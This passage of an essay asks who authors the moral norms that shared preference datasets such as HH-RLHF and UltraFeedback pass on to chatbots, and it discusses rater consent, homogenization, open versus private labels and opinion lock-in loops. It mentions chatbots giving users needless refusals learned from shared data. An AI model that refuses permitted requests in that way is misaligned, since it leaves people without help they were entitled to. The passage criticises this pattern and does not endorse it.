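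Individual raters have very little of this influence. Even one of the 20 or so people who supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons could have changed a hundred labels without any visible effect. Raters have influence as a group, through whatever judgments they shared. Most were probably trying to do a paid task well. They couldn't have known which models would later learn from their choices, since most of those models didn't exist yet, so they can't have agreed to any particular use. Agreeing to compare answers for a fee is also very different from agreeing to set rules for strangers' chatbots.

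Those who write the rating instructions have a stronger claim to be authors than the raters do. Changing one line of UltraFeedback's rubric could have changed the scores of up to 256,000 answers, and the rubric's writers meant to shape what models learn. They also published the dataset so that other developers could train on it. They may not have thought about politics when they gave refusals a middling honesty grade, but they chose that grade knowingly, and no rater did.

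GPT-4 complicates the question of authorship because it could not consent to anything, yet models trained on its labels can inherit its preferences. The people who helped OpenAI train GPT-4 could not consent to this use of its labels either. OpenAI knew that customers would use the model for many kinds of judgments, but it did not choose these particular ones.

Publishing a dataset invites others to use it, so a publisher can expect to have influence. The publisher's main responsibility is to describe the data honestly. Anthropic's researchers did this fairly well, since they warned readers about the red-teaming data in their paper.

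The developer who reuses the data makes the last decision and is usually in the best position to test the result. They can read a few hundred pairs, try a different judge or leave the data out. A small team may not have time to audit 61,000 pairs, but that excuses missing a flaw more than it excuses ignoring a warning in the original paper.

Holding each developer responsible for its own model leaves nobody responsible for the similarity between models. Bommasani and colleagues point out that no single organisation causes homogenization and that one organisation acting alone can't always fix it. A developer can make its own chatbot different by switching to another dataset, but this helps a user only slightly if all the other chatbots still refuse them.

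### Did anyone ask the raters to set norms?

Choosing between two chatbot answers is a strange way to express a moral view, because the person choosing may endorse neither. This was true of the HH-RLHF worker who had to choose between two suggestions for framing homeless people for murder.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists several further ways a label can fail to reflect what a rater values. Raters may rate greetings and routine facts only because the task requires a rating. They may share values but disagree about what "harmless" means. When one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, they may make up a preference on the spot based on whichever quality they noticed first. Even a strong preference between two answers does not establish a rule for other cases.

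One reply is that many of these norms don't need a mandate. Almost any group of raters would want a chatbot to refuse to help rob a bank. If a thousand models learned to refuse from the same 20 people, the models would be right, and more variety would make them worse. Raters can also agree because they noticed the same good reasons.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that raters who all agree may still all be wrong, because they share biases or because unclear instructions led them to judge the wrong thing. The reply also works only where people would broadly agree. Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 real moral dilemmas. The models matched human judgments only when people largely agreed, and the models' reasons drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

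Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the models that developers use as raters. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and checked how well reward models and judge models predicted the average rating. Predictions were less accurate where people disagreed more. They were also less accurate among answers of similar quality, but some of that drop is unavoidable because there is less difference between those answers to predict.

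So the complaint about legitimacy is weak for questions about bank robbery but fairly strong for questions about immigration or euthanasia. It also applies to private data, since a company that hires its own raters and keeps their labels secret has no public mandate either.

### Open labels and closed labels

Outsiders can inspect a public dataset, as Argilla did when it found UltraFeedback's faulty scores, and relabel it, as Movva and colleagues did with LMArena's votes. They can also trace a model's habit to its source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Nobody outside Alibaba could do the same for a moral habit of Qwen3, because the company hasn't published the preferences it used.

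Counting the models trained on a dataset may also mislead about where influence is concentrated. A private set of labels behind one very popular chatbot could affect more conversations than HH-RLHF does through 200 obscure models, and fewer people would be able to object. The concern about a few people setting norms for many applies at least as strongly to that case.

Openness helps developers more directly than it helps users. A person who gets a needless refusal from a chatbot probably doesn't know which dataset led to it, and incomplete model cards may make it impossible to find out. Relabelling the data also moves authorship to whoever corrects the labels, since they now decide what counts as correct.

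Nobody forces a developer to reuse a dataset, but some developers can avoid it more easily than others. The Allen Institute could afford to have GPT-4o rate new answers for Tulu 3. A student who wants to test a training method will, with good reason, take the labels that everyone else uses.

### Feedback loops and lock-in

A shared source would matter more if its influence grew over time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them back, and then learns them again. The users count the same evidence twice because they treat the model as an independent source, although its opinion is partly their own. In the paper, "lock-in" means that one set of beliefs has become dominant and hard to dislodge.

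Their mathematical model has one AI system and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The AI trusts each user to a degree $\lambda_1$, and each user trusts the AI to a degree $\lambda_2$. Everyone eventually reaches the true value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\le 1,$$

and nobody does if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the product is 4, and the group becomes confident in a false answer.

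Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the AI's trust in each user changes with the number of users. If the AI gives the whole population only as much weight as one fully trusted person, then $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$, the product is $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that there is a true value. For a question like "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" it can at most illustrate how opinions might become uniform and overconfident.

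The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each starting with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme by the end. Real people's opinions are harder to change, partly because people aren't instructed to consult an authority 200 times, as the copies were.

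The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across about 840,000 WildChat conversations. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The researchers aren't certain why the drops happened. The conversations also can't show whether OpenAI's models had learned from users' opinions.

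HH-RLHF can't take part in such a loop, because its labels have not changed since Anthropic published them. It can still preserve old judgments, so that a model trained on it today learns to refuse what American crowdworkers disliked in 2022. New datasets are more exposed to the loop, because someone who has used chatbots every day for three years may prefer answers that sound like a chatbot. A developer who collects that person's labels would then also be collecting some of the earlier models' habits. Researchers could check whether this is happening if datasets recorded when each rater made a choice and how much that person used chatbots.
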